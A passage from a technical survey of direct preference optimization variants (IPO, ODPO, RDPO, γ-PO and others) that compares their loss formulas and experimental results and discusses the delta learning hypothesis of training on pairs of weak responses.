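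BCO's gain may also come from stronger updates. When the average lies midway between the two implicit rewards of a pair, BCO pushes both responses with a weight of σ(−m/2), whereas DPO's weight is σ(−m). At a margin of 4, these weights are 0.12 and 0.02, so BCO keeps training on pairs that DPO has almost stopped learning from. Testing DPO at other learning rates or values of beta would show how much of the gain comes from this difference.

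Treating the correct solution separately was not enough by itself either. When the researchers kept only the first term of the BCE loss and dropped the wrong solutions, mathematics accuracy was 45.3%, slightly below the starting model. Unlike ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions, this version preserved performance on IFEval. They attribute the difference to the reference policy, because the loss pushes a solution's probability up less strongly once it is much higher than at the start.

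They also compared their method with DPO plus a supervised term. Their method scored higher on all five tests, but by only 1.4, 0.4 and 0.5 points on the three mathematics tests. On similar tests, scores typically varied by more than a point across repeated samples from the same model. The differences were clearer in Connect Four (26.0 against 21.9) and on IFEval (84.1 against 81.5). DPO plus the supervised term fell below the starting model's score on IFEval, so anchoring the correct solutions somewhat weakened other abilities.

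### Abilities lost with the chosen response anchored

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured such costs in more detail, though for questions about company filings and not mathematics. The study trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with a supervised term and a version of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{u_w}{|y_w|}-\frac{u_l}{|y_l|}\right]\right)-\frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

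Here u_w and u_l are again the log-ratios of the two responses. Beta was 0.5, as was λ, the strength of the supervised term. Training used 549 pairs and updated only a small set of added parameters. In about two thirds of the pairs, the chosen response was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shorter version without the figures and dates. In the others, the rejected response called the wrong software tool.

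Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested three tasks with 160 questions each. Before running six of the seeds, Yuan fixed the main analysis, including a limit of five percentage points for calling an ability preserved.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extract three details from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Write a tool call in a fixed format | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Sort a query into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% |

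The first task met the limit and the second narrowly missed it. In the third, accuracy fell by about 30 points on average, and by at least 16 points in every run. Some errors were invented category names in the right style, such as one made from the words "total revenues" and a date. These peaked at about 20% of answers in the middle of training, then declined. Answers that chose the wrong category increased throughout training, reaching 26% of all answers by the end.

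The supervised term appears to have kept the implicit rewards of chosen responses close to zero, and more than 96% of the margin came from suppressing the rejected ones. By the end, the average margin was about 7, meaning that a typical token in a rejected response had become about a million times less probable relative to the chosen response's tokens. The margin was only about 3 when Yuan measured it without the compressed number format used in training, so its exact size is uncertain.

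Keeping the probability of the chosen responses from falling did not protect correct answers to other prompts. On the sorting task, the log-probability of the correct category fell by 1.47 per token, so each token kept about a quarter of its original probability on average. The preference pairs contained no examples of this task, whose answers are a few words long, while most of the chosen responses had around 200 words. Yuan suggests that this mismatch in format caused the drop, but three tasks are too few to separate its effect from that of other differences. The study also did not include a run without the supervised term, so it is unclear whether the term reduced the damage, worsened it or had no effect.

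The advantage of any one anchoring term may also be smaller than its developers' tests suggest. Yuan cites a controlled comparison by Xiaoyi Li (2026) of 20 DPO variants, none of which did better than ordinary DPO after Li corrected for the number of comparisons.

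## Pairs that differ in how much better the chosen response is

The DPO loss has no input for how much better the chosen response is, but the Bradley–Terry model behind it represents preference strength as how often one response is preferred to the other. If 55 of 100 annotators prefer the chosen response, the average loss over their labels is lowest at a margin of ln(55/45), or 0.20. If 99 of them do, it is lowest at ln(99/1), or 4.60.

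With one label per pair, training can't tell these two pairs apart, and a wider margin always lowers the loss on both.

The Bradley–Terry model also conflates how often people choose a response with how much better they find it. Nearly everyone would choose a summary without a spelling mistake over the same summary with one, although the difference is trivial. Repeated labels would give this pair a large margin, but a rating could show that the improvement is small. Methods that add ratings may therefore change what the margin measures, as well as supplying information that single labels lack.

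### What stops the margin from growing

In practice, margins stay finite partly because some pairs conflict. Suppose that many pairs contain one formal and one informal response, and that the formal one is chosen in 55% of them. The same parameters control formality in all these pairs, so the opposing updates balance at a margin of about 0.20. Single labels on many similar pairs then work like repeated labels on one pair. But a large model can also learn the particular wording of each pair, which lets it fit even contradictory labels.

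The push also fades as the margin grows. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, assumes that pushes below some tolerance τ have no lasting effect, because of random variation between batches, a falling learning rate or the end of training. A pair then effectively stops when the push on its log-probabilities, βσ(−m), equals τ:

$$m_{\mathrm{stop}}=\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

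In one set of experiments, Kruzhilov estimated τ at about 0.0006. With that value, the formula gives a stopping margin of 2.75 for a beta of 0.01 and 5.11 for a beta of 0.1. The formula has no term that depends on the pair, so a pair on which annotators would split 55 to 45 stops at the same margin as one on which they would split 99 to 1, unless training on other pairs keeps the margin from growing that far.

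Developers can also stop training when the loss on held-out pairs starts to rise. Overconfidence raises this loss. If 55% of annotators prefer the chosen response in a pair, a margin of 4.60 gives an average loss of 2.08 across many annotators, compared with 0.69 at the best margin. But early stopping ends training for every pair at once, including those whose margins should still grow. When Yuan instead trained for a fixed 180 updates on pairs that were easy to tell apart, the average margin was about 7, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.9%.

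### IPO's finite target

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), the variant that aims for a fixed margin, deals with this growth directly. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). With u_w and u_l for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, its loss for a pair is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(u_w-u_l-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

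The loss is zero when the difference between the log-ratios is 1/(2β), which is a margin of 0.5 for any β. Beyond that point the loss rises again, so training reduces the difference.

When several annotators label the same pair and a share p of them prefers the chosen response, the average IPO loss is lowest at a margin of p − 1/2, while the average DPO loss is lowest at a margin of log(p/(1 − p)).

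| Annotators who prefer the chosen response | Best margin, DPO | Best margin, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no finite value | 0.50 |

A pair with a single label corresponds to the last row. IPO therefore gives such a pair a finite target margin instead of an unlimited one, but the target is still the same for every pair in an ordinary dataset.

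The squared loss also makes IPO hard to compare with DPO. With a beta of 0.1, IPO's initial push on each log-probability is 10, which is 200 times DPO's. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave IPO a learning rate ten times smaller than DPO's, raised its beta to 0.8 and divided its log-probabilities by response length.

IPO's finite target is not enough by itself to beat DPO reliably. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. IPO did better than DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct (24.0% against 22.5%) but worse on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (38.3% against 46.8%).

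### Offsets that grow with the rating gap

To distinguish strong preferences from weak ones, training needs more than the order of the two responses. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use the gap between two ratings. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset from the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}}=-\log\sigma(m-\text{offset})$$

Suppose two pairs both have a margin of 1, but the first has an offset of 0 and the second has an offset of 2. The first pair has the ordinary DPO loss, 0.313, and its update has a weight of 0.27. The second has a loss of 1.313 and a weight of 0.73. Training therefore weights the second pair's update almost three times as heavily, although the policy separates both pairs equally well.

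Amini and colleagues justify the formula by adding random noise to each implicit reward. For one standard kind of noise, the chance that the chosen response still has the higher reward is σ(m), as under the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that its reward is higher by more than the offset is σ(m − offset). Unlike IPO, the formula doesn't set a finite target for the margin. The push to widen the margin still never reaches zero, but it fades at a margin that is larger than DPO's by exactly the offset.

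In the experiments, the offset was the natural logarithm of the rating gap. A gap of 1 gives an offset of 0, and a smaller gap gives a negative one. At the start of training, when the margin is 0, the weight on a pair works out to:

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{1+\text{gap}}$$

In ODPO, a pair with a gap of 0.1 starts with a weight of 0.09 and a pair with a gap of 6 starts with 0.86, whereas DPO starts both at 0.5. ODPO therefore learns less than DPO from near ties and more from clear preferences.

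For film reviews, this first effect probably dominated. A sentiment classifier rated negative reviews at most 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment differed by at most 0.5, so their offset was always negative. Two with opposite sentiments differed by between 1 and 2, so their offset was between 0 and 0.69.

Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2-Large with DPO and ODPO at 14 values of beta and sampled reviews twice from each trained model. They then kept the results that no other result beat on both sentiment and KL divergence. ODPO produced all of them when training used 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs, and 66% when it used 7,500. These shares show which method was ahead but not by how much, and 66% could be two results out of three.

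The second experiment used GPT-Neo-2.7B and prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came much closer to ODPO, whose share of the unbeaten results fell to 57%. Knowing the strength of each preference seems to help most when there are few pairs to train on.

The third experiment is the closest to ordinary preference training, but its evidence is the weakest. They trained GPT-J with a beta of 0.5 on Reddit summaries that people had rated on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 then compared ODPO's summaries with DPO's on 100 posts at five sampling temperatures. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. Chance can move each figure by about ten points either way, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%.

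Taking the logarithm of the rating gap also helped. On the film reviews, ODPO with logarithmic offsets reached an average reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4. With the raw gap as the offset, it reached the same reward only at a divergence of about 1. Both versions did better than DPO. The best way to convert ratings into margins may differ from task to task.

### When ratings add information

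Viano and colleagues explain how ratings can help distinguish between two strong preferences. If the true reward difference is 5 for one pair and 10 for another, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that about one annotator in 150 would choose the worse response in the first pair, and about one in 22,000 in the second. Even a hundred labels would rarely show which preference is stronger, but two accurate ratings would.

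This is why, in their analysis, the number of labels that methods like DPO need can grow exponentially with the range of the true rewards. With accurate ratings, the growth is only polynomial. Ratings help most when preferences are so one-sided that labels almost always agree.

They derive their main method, RDPO, by adding the rating to the reward in the RLHF objective and then repeating the derivation of DPO. With g for the rating gap, the loss becomes:

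$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(m-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\Big)$$

This is ODPO with an offset proportional to the raw gap. A larger coefficient β₁ means less trust in the ratings. Small values give large offsets, and very large values give ordinary DPO.

A second method, ML-RDPO, keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds a squared term that pulls the margin toward the rating gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}}=-\log\sigma(m)+\frac{(g-m)^2}{2V}$$

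V is the assumed variance of the errors in the ratings. ML-RDPO's target is finite, as in IPO, and differs between pairs, as in ODPO. ML-RDPO can also use pairs without ratings by dropping the squared term for them.

Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models' responses with GPT-4's on two chat benchmarks, which gave six comparisons of the methods. Methods that combined ratings with labels came first in all six, ahead of those that used only one or the other. RDPO won three and came second or third in the rest, ML-RDPO won two, and an older method called RPO won one.

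Two features of the experiments make the cause of these gains less certain. The first is the choice of beta. If the ratings are accurate, RDPO counts the reward twice, so its best policy is the one the RLHF objective would give with a smaller beta, ββ₁/(β + β₁). The experiments set both coefficients to 0.1, so the effective beta is 0.05. DPO was run at 0.1, and a DPO run at 0.05 would help show how much of the gain came from the ratings.

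The second concerns ML-RDPO. With the chosen V of 0.01, the best margin for a pair is never more than 0.01 above its rating gap, so the labels hardly affect that margin. The loss is close to that of Distilled DPO, the ratings-only method in the comparison. But Distilled DPO ran at a learning rate ten times smaller, so the difference between the two methods may be due more to the settings than to the labels.

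### Noisy ratings and different annotators

Ratings can be less reliable than comparisons, as they were for the lawyers in JudgmentBench. Annotators also use scales differently, so a two-point gap from one person may mean as much as a four-point gap from another.

Part of this objection disappears if the same person rates both responses, because their general generosity cancels in the gap, just as the reward level of a prompt cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Their tendency to use a wide or narrow part of the scale doesn't cancel, but logarithmic offsets limit its effect, since doubling every gap only adds 0.69 to each offset. Developers can also ask annotators how strong their preference is instead of asking for absolute scores. For Llama 2, annotators chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and an option for negligible differences.

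In ODPO and RDPO, the label still determines which response training favours, and the rating changes only the strength of the update. If a pair's ratings are swapped, the gap might be −2 instead of 2. With an offset equal to the gap, the initial weight then falls from 0.88 to 0.12, so the model learns less from the pair but doesn't learn the opposite preference.

Viano and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by swapping the two ratings in 10% or 30% of the pairs. Llama-3.1-8B's performance fell quickly with more swaps when β₁ was 1/40, which makes each offset four times the rating gap, but hardly changed when β₁ was 1/10. Adding random noise to the ratings led to the same conclusion. In a test on Mistral-7B, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO when only half of the pairs had ratings.

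Viano and colleagues also prove that, with the right β₁, the bound on RDPO's error is about as good as DPO's no matter how poor the ratings are. Choosing that value requires knowing how accurate the ratings are, but in practice they tried five values on one model and reused the best. Their tests introduced random errors into the ratings of a single language model. Systematic errors don't average out, for example when raters consistently overrate long answers or when one group of annotators uses only the middle of the scale. The experiments are therefore much better evidence against the objection about noise than against the objection about comparability.

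### Margins set by the model itself

Sun and colleagues use no ratings during training. Their method, γ-PO, calculates each pair's offset from the policy's own rewards, with larger offsets for pairs that the policy already separates more widely. A penalty keeps the offsets from becoming too unequal. They reason that a small margin often indicates an ambiguous pair or a wrong label, so training should not push the policy hard to fit such pairs.

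This reverses DPO's usual emphasis on pairs that the policy hasn't learned. Doing so protects against bad labels, but a small margin can also mean that the label is right and the pair is difficult for the model. For example, an expert might easily spot a subtle error in a proof that the policy can't detect. The method measures the model's confidence, which may have little to do with how strongly people prefer the chosen response.

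To test γ-PO, Sun and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from each of four chat models, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. They applied it mainly to SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference policy, divides log-probabilities by length and uses one offset for all pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 34.1% to 39.0%. They report an average improvement of 4.4% over other methods. Pairing the best response with the worst removes many close comparisons, so the data may have contained fewer ambiguous pairs than usual.

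### Beta as a preference scale and a learning speed

Beta multiplies the whole margin, so it sets how much the policy must change to represent a preference of a given strength. Kruzhilov derives this role by allowing annotators' choices to be more or less noisy than the standard model assumes. Beta then equals the coefficient of the KL penalty divided by the scale of that noise. The two can't be estimated separately from the data, so a small beta can mean a weak penalty or unreliable annotators.

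Beta also multiplies the gradient, so a smaller beta slows learning as well as permitting larger changes. Kruzhilov demonstrated these opposing effects by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, using plain gradient descent and five random seeds. Across a twentyfold range of beta, the initial gradient was proportional to beta to within about 2%. The final KL divergence per token was higher with a beta of 0.002 (0.83) than with 0.01 (0.54), as the usual account of beta predicts, but the policy hardly changed with a beta of 0.0005.

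The stopping formula above explains this pattern. If beta is less than twice the tolerance τ, the push is too weak from the first step. As beta grows past that point, the change in log-probabilities rises to a peak at a beta of about 4.6 times τ, then falls. Common optimizers such as AdamW rescale their steps and partly hide the effect, though Kruzhilov still observed it with AdamW at very small values of beta.

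Because the loss depends only on the margin, very different policies can also have the same loss. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.127 whether the log-probability gap has widened by 100 with a beta of 0.02 or by 200 with a beta of 0.01. Kruzhilov did two runs on UltraFeedback with these values of beta, and chose learning rates that made beta times the learning rate the same in both. The validation losses were nearly identical, so selecting beta by validation loss would have missed that the KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 percentage points.

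Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by beta and subtract a constant:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-m}}{2}$$

The best policy stays the same, but every pair now starts with a push of one half, whatever beta is. This makes beta easier to tune and the losses easier to compare. DPO with a suitably adjusted learning rate takes the same steps, so this isn't a better objective. Kruzhilov compared the two in eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3 and found no significant difference in scores.

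Studies of preference strength have the same problem. Changing the offsets, beta or the learning rate can move the policy further from the reference model, so a method may do better in a comparison at one fixed setting simply because it moved the policy by a better amount.

### Allowing for uncertain prompts

A single beta also assumes that annotators are equally reliable on every prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise vary. On a vague prompt, people may disagree often even when one response is much better, because they interpret the request differently. The method gives each prompt a scale q and combines it with an offset that grows with the annotator's stated strength of preference:

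$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{m-\text{offset}}{q}\right)$$

With a margin of 1 and an offset of 2, the loss is 1.31 when q is 1 and 0.97 when q is 2. The policy must reach the same margin in both cases, but a shortfall affects training less when the prompt is uncertain. In another version, q divides only the margin, so an uncertain prompt requires a larger margin.

One comparison can't show how noisy its prompt is, because doubling both the reward difference and the noise leaves every preference probability unchanged. Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimate q from many prompts together. They divide the prompts into five groups and train five preliminary policies, each on all but one group. They then compare each policy's margins on the group it wasn't trained on with the stated strengths, and fit a small network to predict q from features of the prompt. They limit q to between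 0.5 and 2. They caution that q may reflect the preliminary policies' errors as well as disagreement among people.

They trained two Llama models on HelpSteer3 and compared the results with DPO on 800 prompts, using a reward model as the judge. They also reran ODPO and γ-PO, which provides a check on those earlier methods. A win rate of 50% means no difference from DPO, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

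| Method | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Offsets from stated strength | 50.6% (47.2–53.9) | 54.8% (51.4–58.2) |
| ODPO | 51.4% (47.9–54.8) | 52.8% (49.4–56.2) |
| γ-PO applied to DPO | 54.6% (51.3–57.9) | 49.8% (46.4–53.2) |
| Offsets and prompt scale | 55.9% (52.4–59.2) | 55.8% (52.4–59.2) |
| Offsets, prompt scale and division by length | 61.5% (58.1–64.8) | 65.3% (62.0–68.6) |

Information about preference strength alone gave small, inconsistent gains. The best method also divides each response's log-ratio by its length. Without the prompt scale, that method won 56.6% on the 8B model, so neither length nor strength explains its lead. The full method also did best on AlpacaEval, with a length-corrected win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 17.8% without the prompt scale and 16.4% for DPO.

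Khorasani and colleagues trained each model with one random seed, so the intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs. They also didn't fully retune the older methods. β-DPO, which adjusts beta during training, had a win rate of only 8.7% against DPO on the 8B model in their study, whereas Sun and colleagues had found it slightly better than DPO. This reversal suggests that at least one of the studies used settings that suited β-DPO badly. The new method also needs five extra training runs to estimate q.

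### Twenty variants compared with DPO

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), Xiaoyi Li compared DPO variants by training 1.5-billion-parameter models with five seeds per method and measuring their accuracy on GSM8K. These are the results for some of the methods, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the variant were no different from DPO.

| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds | Difference from DPO | p |
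|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | n/a | n/a |
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | 1.6 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| ODPO | 48.4% | 3.2 | −1.4 | 0.453 |

If a researcher tests 19 useless variants at the usual threshold of 0.05, about one will appear to work by chance. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0026. No variant did significantly better than DPO at this threshold, though ORPO and DPO-Positive would have passed without the correction.

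The study doesn't show that the variants are equivalent to DPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* claims an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of at least one percentage point or 0.8 standard deviations. Its own results contradict this, since a 4.1-point difference missed the significance threshold. With five runs per method, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations is only about 20%, even at the uncorrected threshold. To pass the corrected threshold, a variant whose accuracy varied as much as DPO's would need to beat DPO by about six points. For ODPO, the uncorrected 95% interval runs from roughly 5.5 points worse than DPO to 2.7 points better.

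Yuan points out that a study without enough statistical power can't distinguish no change from a change it failed to detect. To support a claim of equivalence, researchers must choose a limit in advance and show that all plausible differences lie within it, which Li's test does not do.

Other details limit the comparison. Twelve of the 20 methods each ended with exactly the same loss under all five seeds, so those runs may not have been independent repetitions. Li describes Cal-DPO's training as pathological because its loss ended between 10 and 45. But with a beta of 0.1, Cal-DPO's squared terms alone add up to 50 before training starts, so a final loss in that range could be an improvement. GSM8K scores each answer only as right or wrong, so it is a poor test of whether ODPO learns finer differences in quality.

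The variation between seeds may be the more useful result. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points when only the seed changed. Many of the gains in this section are a few points and come from one training run per model, so a different seed could remove or reverse some of them.

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a stronger result for a method that replaces binary labels with degrees of quality. The method outperformed DPO in all 21 combinations of model and dataset, each with a p-value below 0.0001, against a threshold of 0.0024 after correction for multiple comparisons. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the tests don't rule out that the settings suited one method better than the other.

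## Learning from pairs in which both responses are weak

The DPO loss rewards a model for separating two responses, whether or not the chosen one is good. This has mostly caused problems so far, but it could also be useful. A developer who has no responses better than the model's own might still improve the model by training it on pairs in which both responses are worse than its own.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference training can teach a model to produce better responses than the chosen ones, even when supervised fine-tuning on those chosen responses makes the model worse. The chosen responses only have to be better than the rejected ones in some informative way, a difference they call the "delta".

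### Counting bold headings

In the simplest experiment, the researchers defined quality as the number of bold headings in a response. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which wrote 5.9 headings on average, on responses with fewer.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 5.9 |
| Supervised | 3 | n/a | 4.4 |
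| Supervised | 2 | n/a | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the model's number of headings towards three. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to fewer taught the model to use more headings, and it went far beyond three. Reversing the pairs lowered the number, and it hardly changed when both responses had three headings, so the effect came from the difference between the two responses.

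Training on such pairs can also push a model too far. The model in the experiment turned almost every word into a heading, because the pairs favored more headings without setting a limit. Someone who prefers three headings to two is unlikely to want that.

### Training an 8B model on answers from smaller models

Geng and colleagues then tried ordinary preference data. They removed responses by stronger models from UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.5 with DPO and fell to 56.1 with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In another test, they trained the same model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average rose to 64.3, compared with 63.2 when they reversed the pairs and 62.7 after supervised fine-tuning on its own answers. The gains from DPO are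 small, but supervised fine-tuning clearly hurt performance in the first test.

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3. Tülu 3's developers built their preference pairs from the responses of much larger models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from an even smaller one, without having any person or model compare the responses.

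| Preference pairs | Chosen model, average of 11 benchmarks | Trained model, average of 11 | Chosen model, GSM8K | Trained model, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 57.2 | n/a | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | several models | 63.0 | several models | 84.2 |

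The best of the cheap datasets did as well as the original. However, Qwen 2.5 3B is weak only on average. It beats Tülu-3-8B-SFT on seven of the 11 benchmarks and scores 63.1 on MATH, compared with Tülu's 31.2, so part of the gain may come from ordinary learning from better answers. The result for Qwen 2.5 1.5B is clearer evidence. It scored almost ten points lower than Tülu-3-8B-SFT on GSM8K, yet training on its answers raised Tülu's score by almost four.

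As a baseline, the researchers also fine-tuned Tülu-3-8B-SFT directly on responses from Qwen models of different sizes. This helped only when the Qwen model was stronger than Tülu. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model produced a larger gain than supervised fine-tuning on responses from the 72B model. The researchers point out that Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already trained on strong demonstrations, so more supervised fine-tuning may have had little to add.

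Labelling the larger model's response as better was fairly accurate, matching GPT-4o's labels for 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off.

### How a difference can point beyond both responses

Geng and colleagues prove a simplified version of their hypothesis for a classifier that gives each input one of two labels. We can picture this classifier as an arrow whose angle to a perfect classifier's arrow determines its accuracy. The classifier is always right at 0 degrees, right 80% of the time at 36 degrees, and right half the time at 90 degrees.

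Two teachers label the same inputs, and the student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's labels. When the teachers agree, the upward and downward pushes cancel and the student learns nothing. When they disagree, the stronger teacher is right more often. Averaged over many inputs, training moves the student's arrow along the difference between the teachers' arrows:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{student}}+\lambda\,(\theta_c-\theta_r)$$

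Here θ_c and θ_r are the arrows of the stronger and weaker teachers, both scaled to length 1, and λ grows as training continues.

Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. The part of each arrow that points in the right direction is the cosine of its angle, which is 0.809 for the student, 0.588 for the stronger teacher and 0.309 for the weaker one. Imitating the stronger teacher would pull the student down towards 70%. But 0.588 − 0.309 = 0.279, which is positive, so adding the difference between the teachers' arrows to the student's arrow increases the part that points in the right direction.

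The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. How much the student can improve depends on how those errors relate to each other and to the student's own errors, as these calculations for the same accuracies show.

| Errors | Student's highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| The teachers err in the same direction, the student in an unrelated one | 87.4% |
| All three err in unrelated directions | 80.2% |
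| The stronger teacher errs in the student's direction, the weaker one in an unrelated direction | 80.0%, before any training |

If the teachers share errors, subtraction removes most of them. If the errors are unrelated, they add up during training, and the student's accuracy would eventually fall to about 57%. If the stronger teacher shares the student's errors, every training step reinforces them and makes the student worse.

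Classifiers with thousands of parameters can err in so many directions that randomly chosen teachers rarely err in the same direction as the student. Geng and colleagues calculate that with these accuracies and more than 2,000 parameters, at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student. But the proof doesn't guarantee a large improvement, and the second row of the table suggests it could be tiny.

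The proof also leaves out the main difficulty with language models, which is that they can move probability from the pair to a response outside it, as policy B did. The proof has only two labels, so any probability that one label loses goes to the other.

### When the models differ in style or safety

Models trained on real responses learn from every consistent difference between them, including undesirable ones. For example, Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into unsafe answers than Qwen 2.5 1.5B. It scores 49.0 for safety on Do-Anything-Now, a benchmark of such tricks, while the smaller model scores 77.7. After Tülu-3-8B-SFT learned to prefer the 3B model's responses to the 1.5B model's, its score fell from 87.7 to 62.3. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered the score, to 68.7, so the prompts may be part of the cause.

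Length and formatting can cause the same problem. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well someone could identify the chosen response from a single stylistic feature. If the chosen model uses the feature in a share p of its responses and the rejected model in a share q, the best accuracy is:

$$\frac12+\frac{|p-q|}{2}$$

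For example, if one model uses bold text in 90% of its responses and the other in 30%, bold text alone is enough to guess the chosen response correctly 80% of the time. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. When many models write the responses and a judge picks between them, a model that often uses bold text sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one.

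Curci and colleagues took the preference data for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and regenerated the responses, using a single pair of models for each new dataset. Training on the original data, in which a judge ranked responses from many models, raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on the single-pair data lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Across the models they trained, reward accuracy was about 27% higher with single-pair data than with the original data, so the models had learned to tell chosen from rejected responses without getting better at the tasks.

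In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the chosen response was longer more than 80% of the time. The OLMo 2 pairs had no length bias but also gave poor results. A classifier given only the formatting of GSM8K answers could tell chosen from rejected responses with 83% accuracy on one set and 100% on another, where chance is 50%.

These results seem to conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on data from a single pair of Qwen 2.5 models worked as well as training it on the original preference data (55.0 against 54.8). Response length may explain part of the difference. In Geng and colleagues' data, the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones, possibly because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that reached the limit. The studies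 also used different generators and trained different models, and neither tested which difference mattered.

Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so their evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect. Using responses from nine models without a judge raised the average gain in three of four models, for example from 0.8 to 2.0 points in Gemma 2 2B. But the judged data still did much better, so variety alone explains only part of its advantage.

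Training on pairs can also fail when one response seems better than the other. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7B search model's answers to those of the 3B version, and its score on a question-answering benchmark fell by 1.3 points. Geng and colleagues made Tülu-3-8B-SFT worse by training it on responses from Qwen's 72B model paired with responses from its 14B or 32B model. Both responses in a pair lost probability during training, and the researchers suspect that this pushed the model away from good answers, much as training on pairs of refusals made chat models refuse less.

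### Does the quality of the chosen response matter more?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that DPO's results depend mainly on how good the chosen responses are. Their central theorem assumes that chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then proportional to:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

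DPO starts from the reference policy and favours responses that are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that expecting a policy much better than the chosen responses would be unreasonable, but their formula allows one, as an invented example with a beta of 1 shows.

| Kind of response | Reference policy | Among chosen | Among rejected | Chosen divided by rejected | After DPO |
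|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 40% | 20% | 2 | 77.4% |
| Fair | 30% | 40% | 40% | 1 | 19.4% |
| Poor | 10% | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 3.2% |

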